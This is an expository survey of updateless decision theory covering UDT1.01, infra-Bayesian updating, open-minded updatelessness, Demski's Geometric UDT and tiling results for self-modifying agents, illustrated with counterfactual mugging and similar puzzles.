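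This method is the starting point for UDT1.01. It moves towards a policy that no small change would improve, which may not be the best policy overall. Diffractor hopes this will usually be good enough, because gradient methods tend to work well in problems with very many dimensions. This hope is reasonable, but people who want UDT to guarantee coordination between copies would get less than UDT1.1 was meant to provide.

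### Observations that nobody can plan for

Diffractor distinguishes *plannable* observations, for which the agent can write down a response in advance, from *unplanned* ones, for which it can't or didn't. "If it rains, take an umbrella" is a response to a plannable observation. To choose that rule, the agent had to estimate how much it would dislike getting wet. A different estimate would have led it to choose another rule, so the estimate also counts as an observation.

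If the agent also plans for its estimates, with rules such as "if I calculate that getting wet is worth −3, take an umbrella", it has to work out how good each rule is, and the results are further unplanned observations. Each time it adds rules for those results, the table of rules gets larger and creates more calculations outside it. Running a logical inductor for a while and then fixing the policy doesn't avoid this, because the inductor's outputs are also unplanned observations. An agent that wants a good policy therefore has to react to some of its own thinking without having planned how.

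Reacting to information has an obvious advantage. If *x* is what happens, *y* is the action and *f*(*x*, *y*) is the payoff, then

max_y E[*f*(*x*, *y*)] ≤ E[max_y *f*(*x*, *y*)].

On the left, the agent chooses the same action in every case, while on the right it chooses after seeing *x*. For example, if the agent wins 1 for correctly naming the result of a fair coin toss, it wins 0.5 on average with a fixed guess and 1 if it sees the result before guessing.

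A lookup table that lists an action for each *x* does just as well as observing *x* and then choosing an action, provided that the table doesn't affect the probability of *x*. If the table does affect it, as when a predictor reads the table, choosing the whole table at once can be better. But the agent can only choose a good table if it knows the payoffs and how the table affects the probabilities, and it usually has to learn both.

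Diffractor therefore gave up on complete updatelessness and set a more modest goal. An agent that uses observations it didn't plan for should never do worse than if it had committed to a fixed action for each situation it could plan for, because that would mean its ability to think was harming it.

### Kosoy's update rule

Diffractor took a model from infra-Bayesianism, whose update rule makes an agent dynamically consistent. Without that rule, an agent that plans for the worst of several environments can abandon its original plan when it conditions each environment on what it has seen.

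Counterfactual mugging, for example, can be modeled with two environments, one in which the predictor expects the agent to pay on heads and one in which the predictor expects it to refuse. Neither environment can react to the agent's policy. To exclude false predictions, infra-Bayesians assign infinite utility to any outcome in which the prediction turns out wrong, so an agent that plans for the worst case ignores those outcomes. Before the toss, the worst case for paying is a correct prediction, worth $450 on average, and the worst case for refusing is worth nothing, so the agent plans to pay.

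If the coin lands heads and the agent conditions in the ordinary way, the worst case for paying becomes −$100 while the worst case for refusing is still zero, so the agent refuses. Kosoy's rule prevents this by keeping two extra numbers for each environment: λ, the probability of reaching the present situation, and *b*, the expected utility contributed by the branches that do not reach it. In the environment where the predictor expects payment, λ is a half and *b* is $500. Paying is therefore worth ½ × (−$100) + $500 = $450, as it was before the toss. Refusing is worth zero, so the agent pays.

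Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the rule as

(λμ, *b*) ↦ (λμ*L*, *b* + λμ((1 − *L*)*g*)).

Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, *g* is the utility of a history, and *L* is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others. The first part keeps the histories that are still possible, and the second adds the expected utility of the rest to *b*. With only one environment, *b* is the same for every action the agent can now take, so the rule gives the same choices as ordinary Bayesian updating. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993.

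Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. In a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one, it took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best strategy. However, the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that the method can find the right action in a known problem, but not that an agent could discover on its own that somebody is predicting it.

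The method also has limits in theory, and infra-Bayesian agents need further changes to handle transparent Newcomb. In this problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts $1 million in the big one only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing the money. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the agent finds the big box empty and never gets to prove the prediction false. The infinite reward therefore never applies, and the agent has to treat the empty box as a possible worst case whatever its policy is.

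Diffractor based UDT1.01 on the idea that λ and *b* summarise everything the agent needs to know about the branches it is not in, but did not adopt worst-case planning. An agent may learn from experience that keeping secrets tends to benefit it, even when revealing one looks harmless, without knowing exactly which situations the habit improves. It can therefore track how each action affects its expected utility and the probability of being where it is, and leave out the effects on every other observation. This takes about |A|·|O|^*n* numbers.

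| What the agent has to keep track of | Approximate formula | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any response to its whole policy | \|O\|^(*n*+1) · \|A\|^(\|O\|^*n*) | 275 billion | a 312-digit number |
| Locally affine effects on every observation | \|A\| · \|O\|^(2*n*) | 2,048 | 2.1 million |
| Effects on expected utility only | \|A\| · \|O\|^*n* | 64 | 2,048 |

With two actions and two observations, the last figure still doubles with every extra step. If the agent could sort similar situations into a manageable number of groups, the computation required might grow only polynomially. Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to do this, which leaves the method impractical for long tasks.

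### Which past self to consult

UDT1.01 estimates the value of doing slightly more of each action by adding up four terms. They use the beliefs of different selves.

The *causal* term covers an action's ordinary effects on the future. For these, the agent uses its present beliefs.

The *retrocausal* term covers a decision's effects on the past through prediction. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver rescues you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him $10,000 once you reach town. Deciding to pay therefore makes it more likely that he rescued you. For such effects, the agent uses the beliefs of the past self that expected to be affected by the decision.

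Some retrocausal effects count against paying. In XOR Blackmail, your house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to deal with. A predictor sends you a letter if either you have termites or you will respond to the letter by sending $100, but not both. Your policy doesn't affect whether you have termites, but it does affect when you get the letter. If your policy is to pay, you get it whenever you don't have termites, and you lose $199 on average. If your policy is to refuse, you get it only when you do have termites, and you lose $100 on average.

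The *acausal* term covers effects on other branches, as in counterfactual mugging. For these effects, the agent uses the beliefs of its latest self that did not yet know which branch it would be in. In the mugging, that is the self just before the coin landed.

The fourth term corrects for mistakes that a past self could foresee. An early commitment can have effects that a later decision doesn't, and the later self may fail to allow for this. Diffractor derived this term, rather than adding it by hand, while working out which algorithm would most improve an arbitrary way of reacting to unplanned information.

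These rules give a definite answer to Joe Carlsmith's question about which earlier standpoint a person should judge a policy from. Diffractor rejects four alternatives. A self in another branch can't bind you, and there may be no fact about what it would believe if the digits of pi were different. You can't yet access your future self's beliefs. A past self more recent than the one the rules pick already knows how the coin landed and sees no reason to pay. A more distant past self would rather leave the decision to a later self that knows more and can still make the commitment.

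The agent may break the resulting promises. In an example with illustrative figures, the agent estimates before the coin toss that paying on heads would gain it $500 on average through the tails branch and cost it $50 on average through the heads branch. After heads, it learns that losing $100 now would do as much harm as losing $2,000. Weighted by the one-half chance of heads, that harm is equivalent to $1,000, which exceeds the $500 gain, so the agent keeps the money. An agent following UDT1.1 would keep it only if its original policy had provided for this discovery.

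### What the optimality claim says

In the setting of Diffractor's proof, the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step. After each plannable history *h*, it also has a set of beliefs about its expected utility, its own policy and the influence of its actions. It may react to *h* by choosing at random among several algorithms, each of which turns those beliefs into an action. Call this mixture π(*h*), and let *A* be any rival algorithm. The claim is that, for every mixture, history and rival, and for a small enough ε,

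(1 − ε)π(*h*) + ε·UDT1.01

does at least as well as

(1 − ε)π(*h*) + ε·*A*.

Therefore, no matter how the agent currently reacts to *h*, using UDT1.01 slightly more often is at least as good as any other small change. Diffractor compares this to finding that the best way to improve any meal is to replace a little of it with salt, so the ideal meal would be a giant cube of salt.

The agent compares small changes using its own beliefs, so UDT1.01 can recommend a bad action with full confidence if those beliefs are wrong. Diffractor called the assumptions behind the proof "concerningly strong" and promised to discuss them later in the sequence.

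The argument for waiting assumes that an action is worth no less when the agent decides on it later. If that holds, and the agent expects its later estimates to equal its present ones on average, waiting should never hurt, because the best action by the later estimates will be worth at least as much, on average, as the action it would choose now. The assumption fails against a simple opponent who can see a commitment made now but can't predict what the agent will decide after more thought. The drivers in Chicken face this problem. Soto's remark that Diffractor's results assume little harmful information is therefore fair, although the fourth term is meant to correct for some of these cases.

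### Connecting it to a logical inductor

Diffractor wanted a logical inductor to supply the beliefs, but could not use an ordinary one directly in UDT1.01. The agent has to work out what an earlier self would have believed about situations that self never considered. With an ordinary inductor, the agent would have to compute all of the early beliefs together to find any one of them, because the inductor's traders can base a bet on the price of any other statement.

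The fifth post proposes a way round this, using an imaginary hotel with infinitely many floors. Each mathematical statement has a room on the floor that matches its length. Traders carry their money upwards, and those betting on a floor can see prices only from that floor or below, on the same day or earlier. Each price therefore depends on finitely many others, so the agent can wait until a new question arises to compute what its early self would have believed about it.

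In the simplest version, the early self gets thinking time proportional to the length of the question. This suggests a rule for when to pay in counterlogical mugging. If the predictor asks about the trillionth digit of pi, the question is short, so the early self doesn't have time to work out the answer, and the agent pays. If the predictor asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the early self can see that it is, and the agent doesn't pay. One commenter objected that the difficulty of the calculation is irrelevant, and that what matters is whether you trust that the predictor hadn't already done the calculation and would really have paid you. That is a good reason to be suspicious of a mugger, but an honest predictor could still ask about an easy fact.

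The hotel makes early beliefs computable, but it also weakens Diffractor's argument that an agent would want to rewrite itself to use UDT1.01. That argument relies on a bet that exploits any mismatch between the agent's present expected utility and its forecasts of later estimates. Those forecasts involve longer statements, so the bet needs prices from higher floors, which the hotel does not allow. Diffractor had not solved this problem, which leaves a serious gap in the case for the algorithm.

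Another problem is that a trader can set an extreme price with a tiny amount of money if nobody bets against it. It could then make the agent believe its own actions have great influence in a huge number of situations, and so lock in bad early decisions. Diffractor suggested using auctions, in which traders would have to put down a substantial sum for each claim of influence, but had not worked out how to run them.

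Early beliefs about extremely long statements will also be unreliable, because a trader that makes sure to get its money back can take only a little of it to very high floors, where a more patient trader can outbid it. The agent can tolerate this unreliability only if it thinks that decisions in the distant future have almost no influence on its early self. It can then ignore its early self and consult a later one.

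The Alignment Forum lists five of the ten planned posts. According to the description of *UDT1.01* on LessWrong, the eighth will contain the algorithm, but no sixth post appears to have followed. Others cannot check the optimality claim until Diffractor publishes the full algorithm and proof.

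## Abram Demski's case for revising the prior

Under UDT1.01, an agent works out which past self to consult but doesn't change that self's beliefs. It could instead replace a bad prior with a better one. Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed this in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) for agents that haven't yet thought of every relevant possibility. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving advanced AI, published their post.

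Halfway through a board game, a player may discover a rule they had never considered, which is different from having thought it unlikely. A closed-minded updateless agent that made a similar discovery would stick to its original plan. An open-minded one works out what its prior should have been at the start, given the possibilities it now knows about, and switches to the best policy under that prior. The proposal was a response to commitment races, which could push an early AI into making commitments before it had thought of, say, the ideas of fairness its rivals might hold.

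In their main example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and chooses the best reply. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the other driver swerves, −1 if she gives way, and −10 in a crash. She plans to go straight whatever happens, because a driver who predicts this will swerve. Then the other driver goes straight anyway, and Alice thinks for the first time of "crazy" drivers who go straight whatever her policy is. Let *p* be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to meeting one. Her original plan has an expected payoff of −10*p*, and giving way to anyone who goes straight has a payoff of −1, so she should give way if *p* is above 10%. Alice has revised her prior but not updated it, since she doesn't use the fact that this driver is going straight as evidence to raise *p*.

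A normal driver can take advantage of this by going straight just to make Alice think of crazy drivers. She then gives way and gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that refuses to revise its plan whenever revising would expose it to such tricks, but that agent crashes when it meets a driver who really is crazy. They prefer the agent that can be tricked. Jesse Clifton has since argued that open-mindedness only encourages others to tell you things you would have wanted to know from the start. That is true when judged by the new prior, so the defence depends on how good the new prior is.

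The proposal doesn't include a rule for setting that prior. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities, but a newly discovered possibility can also affect how likely the old ones are. Clifton later said that an agent might also revise its prior by reflecting philosophically on the principles for choosing one.

Soto thinks all this leaves the trade-off between learning and commitment in place, and only explores which partial commitments look safest given what we now believe. Clifton replied that if an agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded could hurt it, such as rivals who would punish it, the theory itself can recommend closing its mind, and that if it knows of none, assuming that open-mindedness does more harm than good would be arbitrary. This is a reasonable defence of open-mindedness as a standard for making choices. But it concedes Soto's point,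 because an agent that knows of such reasons may still have to stop learning to get the benefits of commitment.

### A mugging that never ends

Abram Demski made a broader case for revising the prior in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, posted in August 2024. He begins with a counterfactual mugging in which you lose the coin toss and give the predictor $100. A week later, the predictor asks for another $100 for the same toss and says it will return every week forever. Had you won, it would have given you $10,000 for every week in which it predicted you would pay.

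Under a prior that gives each result a half, each payment is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

By the hundredth week you have lost $10,000, and the calculation is the same. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by then. If you would still happily pay, he asks you to imagine that the predictor used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

The example did not persuade some readers. One would pay every time if the mugging used a coin flip, and another saw no difference between repeated muggings and a single mugging that asks for a recurring payment. UDT treats the two cases alike, since in both it compares the policies "pay forever" and "refuse forever" under the prior. Demski agreed that the example mainly persuades people who already share his intuition, and he thought his next example was better.

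### Lizard World

When people say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging, they usually assume its prior matches the puzzle. To pay, a real agent would have to learn about the world and become confident that it was facing a mugging. Its prior would also have to contain nothing else that outweighed the gain from paying. Demski thinks this last condition is implausible.

Suppose your prior gave you a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they reward anyone whose policy is to behave that way. You find yourself on Earth, where someone offers you a single mugging with the stakes above. You now know you will never get the lizards' reward, but UDT still gives Lizard World half the weight, so under UDT you refuse to pay if that reward is worth more than $4,950.

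Agents need broad priors to learn about many possible worlds, but a broad prior contains many strange worlds like this one. An updateless agent with such a prior may therefore never act on what it learns.

One commenter pointed out that updateful agents suffer from bad priors too. An agent might think it likely that a god who never intervenes in life will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski replied that UDT has a much worse problem. An updateful agent can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis when the evidence counts against it, and people can correct its estimates of its actions' value. Neither helps UDT with Lizard World, because UDT uses only the prior probability. The apple case is hard for both kinds of agent, since a reward after death leaves no evidence during life. They differ when observation can rule out a hypothesis, as when an updateful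 agent sees that it is on Earth and stops caring about the lizards.

Another commenter thought that opposite worlds might cancel out, with as many anti-lizards punishing an action as lizards rewarding it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he still doubted that everything would cancel. He expected that an agent whose broad prior wasn't designed with this in mind would often be influenced more by imaginary worlds than by what it knew about its own world.

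### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposed two ways to state what is missing. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ the beliefs it would have after updating on its first *n* observations.

*Learning-UDT* requires that, for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ.

*Eventual Learning* requires that the agent at time *t* follows UDT with P_f(*t*) as its prior, where *f*(*t*) keeps growing without limit.

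An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning stops following its original prior, P₀. But one that satisfies Learning-UDT must eventually do what P₀ and every later set of beliefs recommend, which is possible only if those recommendations end up the same.

For example, suppose an agent always uses its beliefs from ten weeks earlier, which satisfies Eventual Learning. In the repeated mugging it pays for ten weeks and then refuses, because the beliefs it uses now include the result of the toss. It loses $1,000, and would have gained $100,000 had the coin landed the other way. If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, the beliefs the agent uses never include the latest result, so it keeps paying. In the single-coin case, no agent can satisfy Learning-UDT, because paying forever is optimal under P₀ and refusing is optimal under the later beliefs. Learning-UDT can therefore be satisfied only with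 a prior that excludes such cases.

Demski does not insist on Eventual Learning as a rule of rationality. A fully updateful agent also satisfies it, and he wants an agent that learns more slowly. He considers the objection that UDT sacrifices its own branch only for a good reason, and that both conditions require it to ignore that reason. Leaving endless links between branches out of the prior looks like self-deception unless no such links exist. Demski concedes that such links are possible, but compares excluding them to a standard assumption in learning theory, that exploring won't lead the agent into a deadly trap. He also replies that a reason found in the prior is not necessarily a good one. That reply is convincing if the agent has some standard for judging priors, which neither condition provides.

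### Bargaining between branches

Scott Garrabrant, a co-inventor of logical induction, and Diffractor suggested treating the choice of policy as a bargain between branches. Demski illustrates this with someone who has $500 and will receive five mugging offers, all on the same coin toss. The person chooses how often to pay by maximising the product of their final wealth in the two branches. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to divide gains, with a fallback of $0 for each branch.

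| Times you pay | Wealth in the branch that gains | Wealth in the branch that pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice is best. An ordinary UDT agent would pay all five times. Its average wealth would be $25,250 instead of $10,400, but it would have nothing left in the branch where it pays. Bargaining might also limit the influence of Lizard World, if a fair bargain gives little weight to worlds that require large sacrifices from all the others.

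Demski admits that the example is loose. The branch that pays gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to bargain unless the mugging is part of a larger deal. The answer also depends on what happens if the branches fail to agree. If they would then refuse the mugging and keep the $500, the branch that pays could only lose by agreeing to pay, so no bargain would include a payment.

### Learning which prior is right

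The most direct argument for revising the prior concerns AI design. Demski imagines that people know the correct human utility function and can build a UDT agent to maximise it, but still have to choose the agent's prior. If the prior is too broad, the AI will make sacrifices for worlds that people don't believe in. If it contains too much knowledge, the AI will turn down bargains that people would want it to make. The obvious choice is the prior that humans have, but nobody knows exactly what that is. The AI should therefore find out and act on what it learns, instead of hedging forever between candidate priors. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

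Demski argues that an agent doesn't have to rely on its present prior, because it can trust beliefs it can't yet spell out, such as those of a better-informed friend or its own later self. Its present beliefs may be too limited to represent everything its later self might believe, so it may not be able to plan for all of it in advance.

A commenter called cousin_it didn't see why the AI needed to update at all. Suppose one envelope contains $100, another leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation shows which is which. A UDT agent with enough time will adopt the policy of doing the computation and opening the right envelope, so it benefits from the answer without changing its prior.

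Demski agreed that this works for ordinary hypotheses. Suppose an AI thinks humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and will soon be able to tell which. Filling the universe with what humans value is worth 90 if they value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows, which are easier to make. Anything else is worth nothing. Learning what humans value and making it has an expected utility of ½ × 90 + ½ × 100 = 95, the highest of the four policies.

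The result changes if the correct value also applies to other possible worlds. For instance, if puppies are what matters, they matter just as much in the world where people value rainbows. Diffractor named such hypotheses "nosy neighbours". Always making rainbows now scores 100 in each world if rainbows are what matters, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 100. Making what people want still scores 95.

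| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make the one people don't want | 0 | 95 |
| Make the one people want | 95 | 95 |

The AI therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies. cousin_it asked how it could make sense to value things in a world that isn't real. In *Geometric UDT*, a follow-up from November 2025, Demski explains that a utility function could count the puppies in a simulation of the other world, or in a mathematical description of it. People who care about what happens in abstract mathematical structures already have values of this kind.

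One reader of the follow-up thought that always making rainbows was the right answer, since neither hypothesis distinguishes between the worlds and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even odds meant that people want a half-and-half mixture. But if people have one true value and don't know which, always making rainbows gives them a 50% chance of getting nothing they care about, which the AI could have avoided. He wants a guarantee that holds whatever the true values are, and maximising expected utility doesn't provide one. Someone willing to take the gamble would have no reason to object to always making rainbows.

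Demski's proposed remedy, also called Geometric UDT, turns the bargaining idea into a rule. The fallback is whatever an updateful agent would do, and the AI chooses the policy π that maximises

∏ (EUᵢ(π) − EUᵢ(fallback)),

the product of each hypothesis's gain over the fallback. In the nosy example, the fallback is worth 90 if puppies are what matters and 100 if rainbows are. No policy improves on one figure without lowering the other, so always making rainbows is ruled out.

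The rule fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. The best available product is then zero, and the AI becomes indifferent between the fallback and policies that would benefit every other hypothesis. The fallback also makes the agent refuse to pay in the original mugging if each result of the coin toss counts as a separate hypothesis, because the branch that pays can never gain. Whether Geometric UDT keeps the benefits of updatelessness therefore depends on how its designer divides the prior into hypotheses.

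### Is a general solution possible?

Another commenter on Demski's 2024 post held much the same view as Soto. The commenter saw no general way to tell safe updates from unsafe ones, because somebody could punish the agent even for learning which prior it endorses. The commenter thought researchers should stop looking for a general formula and study particular environments instead, for example by asking which ways of getting information from humans are safe.

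Demski replied that an agent could accept the repeated mugging some of the time, getting part of the benefit without sacrificing too much in one branch. The commenter answered that each individual decision still has to be updateful or updateless. Demski saw no conflict between these views, and he was right about the logic, because dividing decisions between the two approaches doesn't remove the trade-off in any one of them. Their actual disagreement was about research. Demski thought results that depend on simplifying assumptions could still be informative, as Newtonian gravity is, and that researchers could make the assumptions more realistic over time.

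### Would an updateless agent keep its own decision procedure?

A decision procedure *tiles* if an agent using it would keep it when free to rewrite itself or build a successor. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* gives the usual argument that UDT tiles. A UDT agent already honours every commitment it would have wanted to make, so it has no need to rewrite itself. The argument counts against revising the prior, because an agent that expects to update has a reason to turn itself into one that won't.

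Demski wrote in 2024 that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that UDT tiles. He also suspected that an agent with a broad prior would rewrite itself, since it could notice the same learning problem he had noticed.

A commenter gave another reason to doubt the conjecture, based on an argument in Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build one that never pays or one that follows an updateless version of EDT. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build the updateless kind, and that two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike. Her updateless successor would therefore pay, expecting to gain about ½ × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice's choice of successor gives her no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do, and whatever they do, she saves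 $1 by building the one that never pays.

An updateless agent could be in Alice's position relative to its later self, whose decisions may be linked to different things in the world. Demski replied that every tiling result depends on assumptions, so the useful question is when UDT tiles. To exclude this case, he would assume that a decision has the same links to the rest of the world as an earlier act of self-modification that forces it. The commenter agreed that this would be enough but thought it was a big assumption. A human programming an AI to take an action might be linked mostly to other humans, while the AI taking it a thousand years later might be linked mostly to other superintelligences.

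In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) gave the first tiling theorems for UDT that they knew of, which they describe as mathematical sketches. The theorem for UDT1.1 assumes that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. Under this assumption, for every policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it and has the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof is easy because UDT1.1 chooses its whole policy at once, so it has no later decisions that it needs to trust.

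This theorem also weakens Demski's suggestion that an agent with a broad prior would rewrite itself. The lizards reward a policy, which the theorem's assumption allows, so a UDT1.1 agent with Lizard World in its prior would keep obeying them and see no advantage in rewriting itself.

UDT1.0, which chooses each action separately, has to trust decisions it hasn't yet made. Even when its choices match, they can match on the worse option. Suppose it must press a button twice, with no memory of the first press, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will probably press red, it presses red too. One of the theorems for UDT1.0 simply assumes that such problems don't arise. The most substantial theorem relies on five narrower assumptions:

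- Each self-modification changes the response to only one observation and can't force further self-modifications.
- Forcing a later response is worth the same as only pretending to self-modify and then giving that response anyway.
- The agent knows that it will follow UDT1.0, though not which action this will produce.
- The response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair of responses to two observations.
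- The agent expects whatever response it later finds best to be worth at least as much as the best one it could specify now.

Together these assumptions imply that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The second implies that any forced response is worth the same as one the agent could give without being forced. The others imply that the agent expects its later self to choose at least as well.

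The second assumption excludes Alice's case, so the theorem doesn't answer Finnveden's argument. Forcing Alice's successor to keep its money gives her no evidence about Bob's successor, but if hers chose to keep it, that would be evidence that Bob's would too. Demski and colleagues are more concerned about the last assumption, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption by allowing the agent's estimates to fall short, as long as the average shortfall shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

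These theorems take the prior as given, but *Understanding Trust* acknowledges that the early beliefs of an agent that learns by reasoning are close to arbitrary. The paper aims for such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous. Its example is a mugging for $10 against $100 with a biased coin, after some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of the losing result is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that an agent built on a modified logical inductor could reason this way about its own computations.

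*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 post by someone who had spent a week discussing UDT with its developers, questions whether consistency over time is worth this much effort. An agent that is updateless about logic could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. The post suggests starting with EDT and letting the agent use everything it currently knows to decide what to commit to. Such an agent would rewrite itself, so its decision procedure wouldn't tile. It could also make bad commitments immediately, when it knew almost nothing. The post responds that nobody should let a new agent modify itself unless they can safely undo the changes and restart it.
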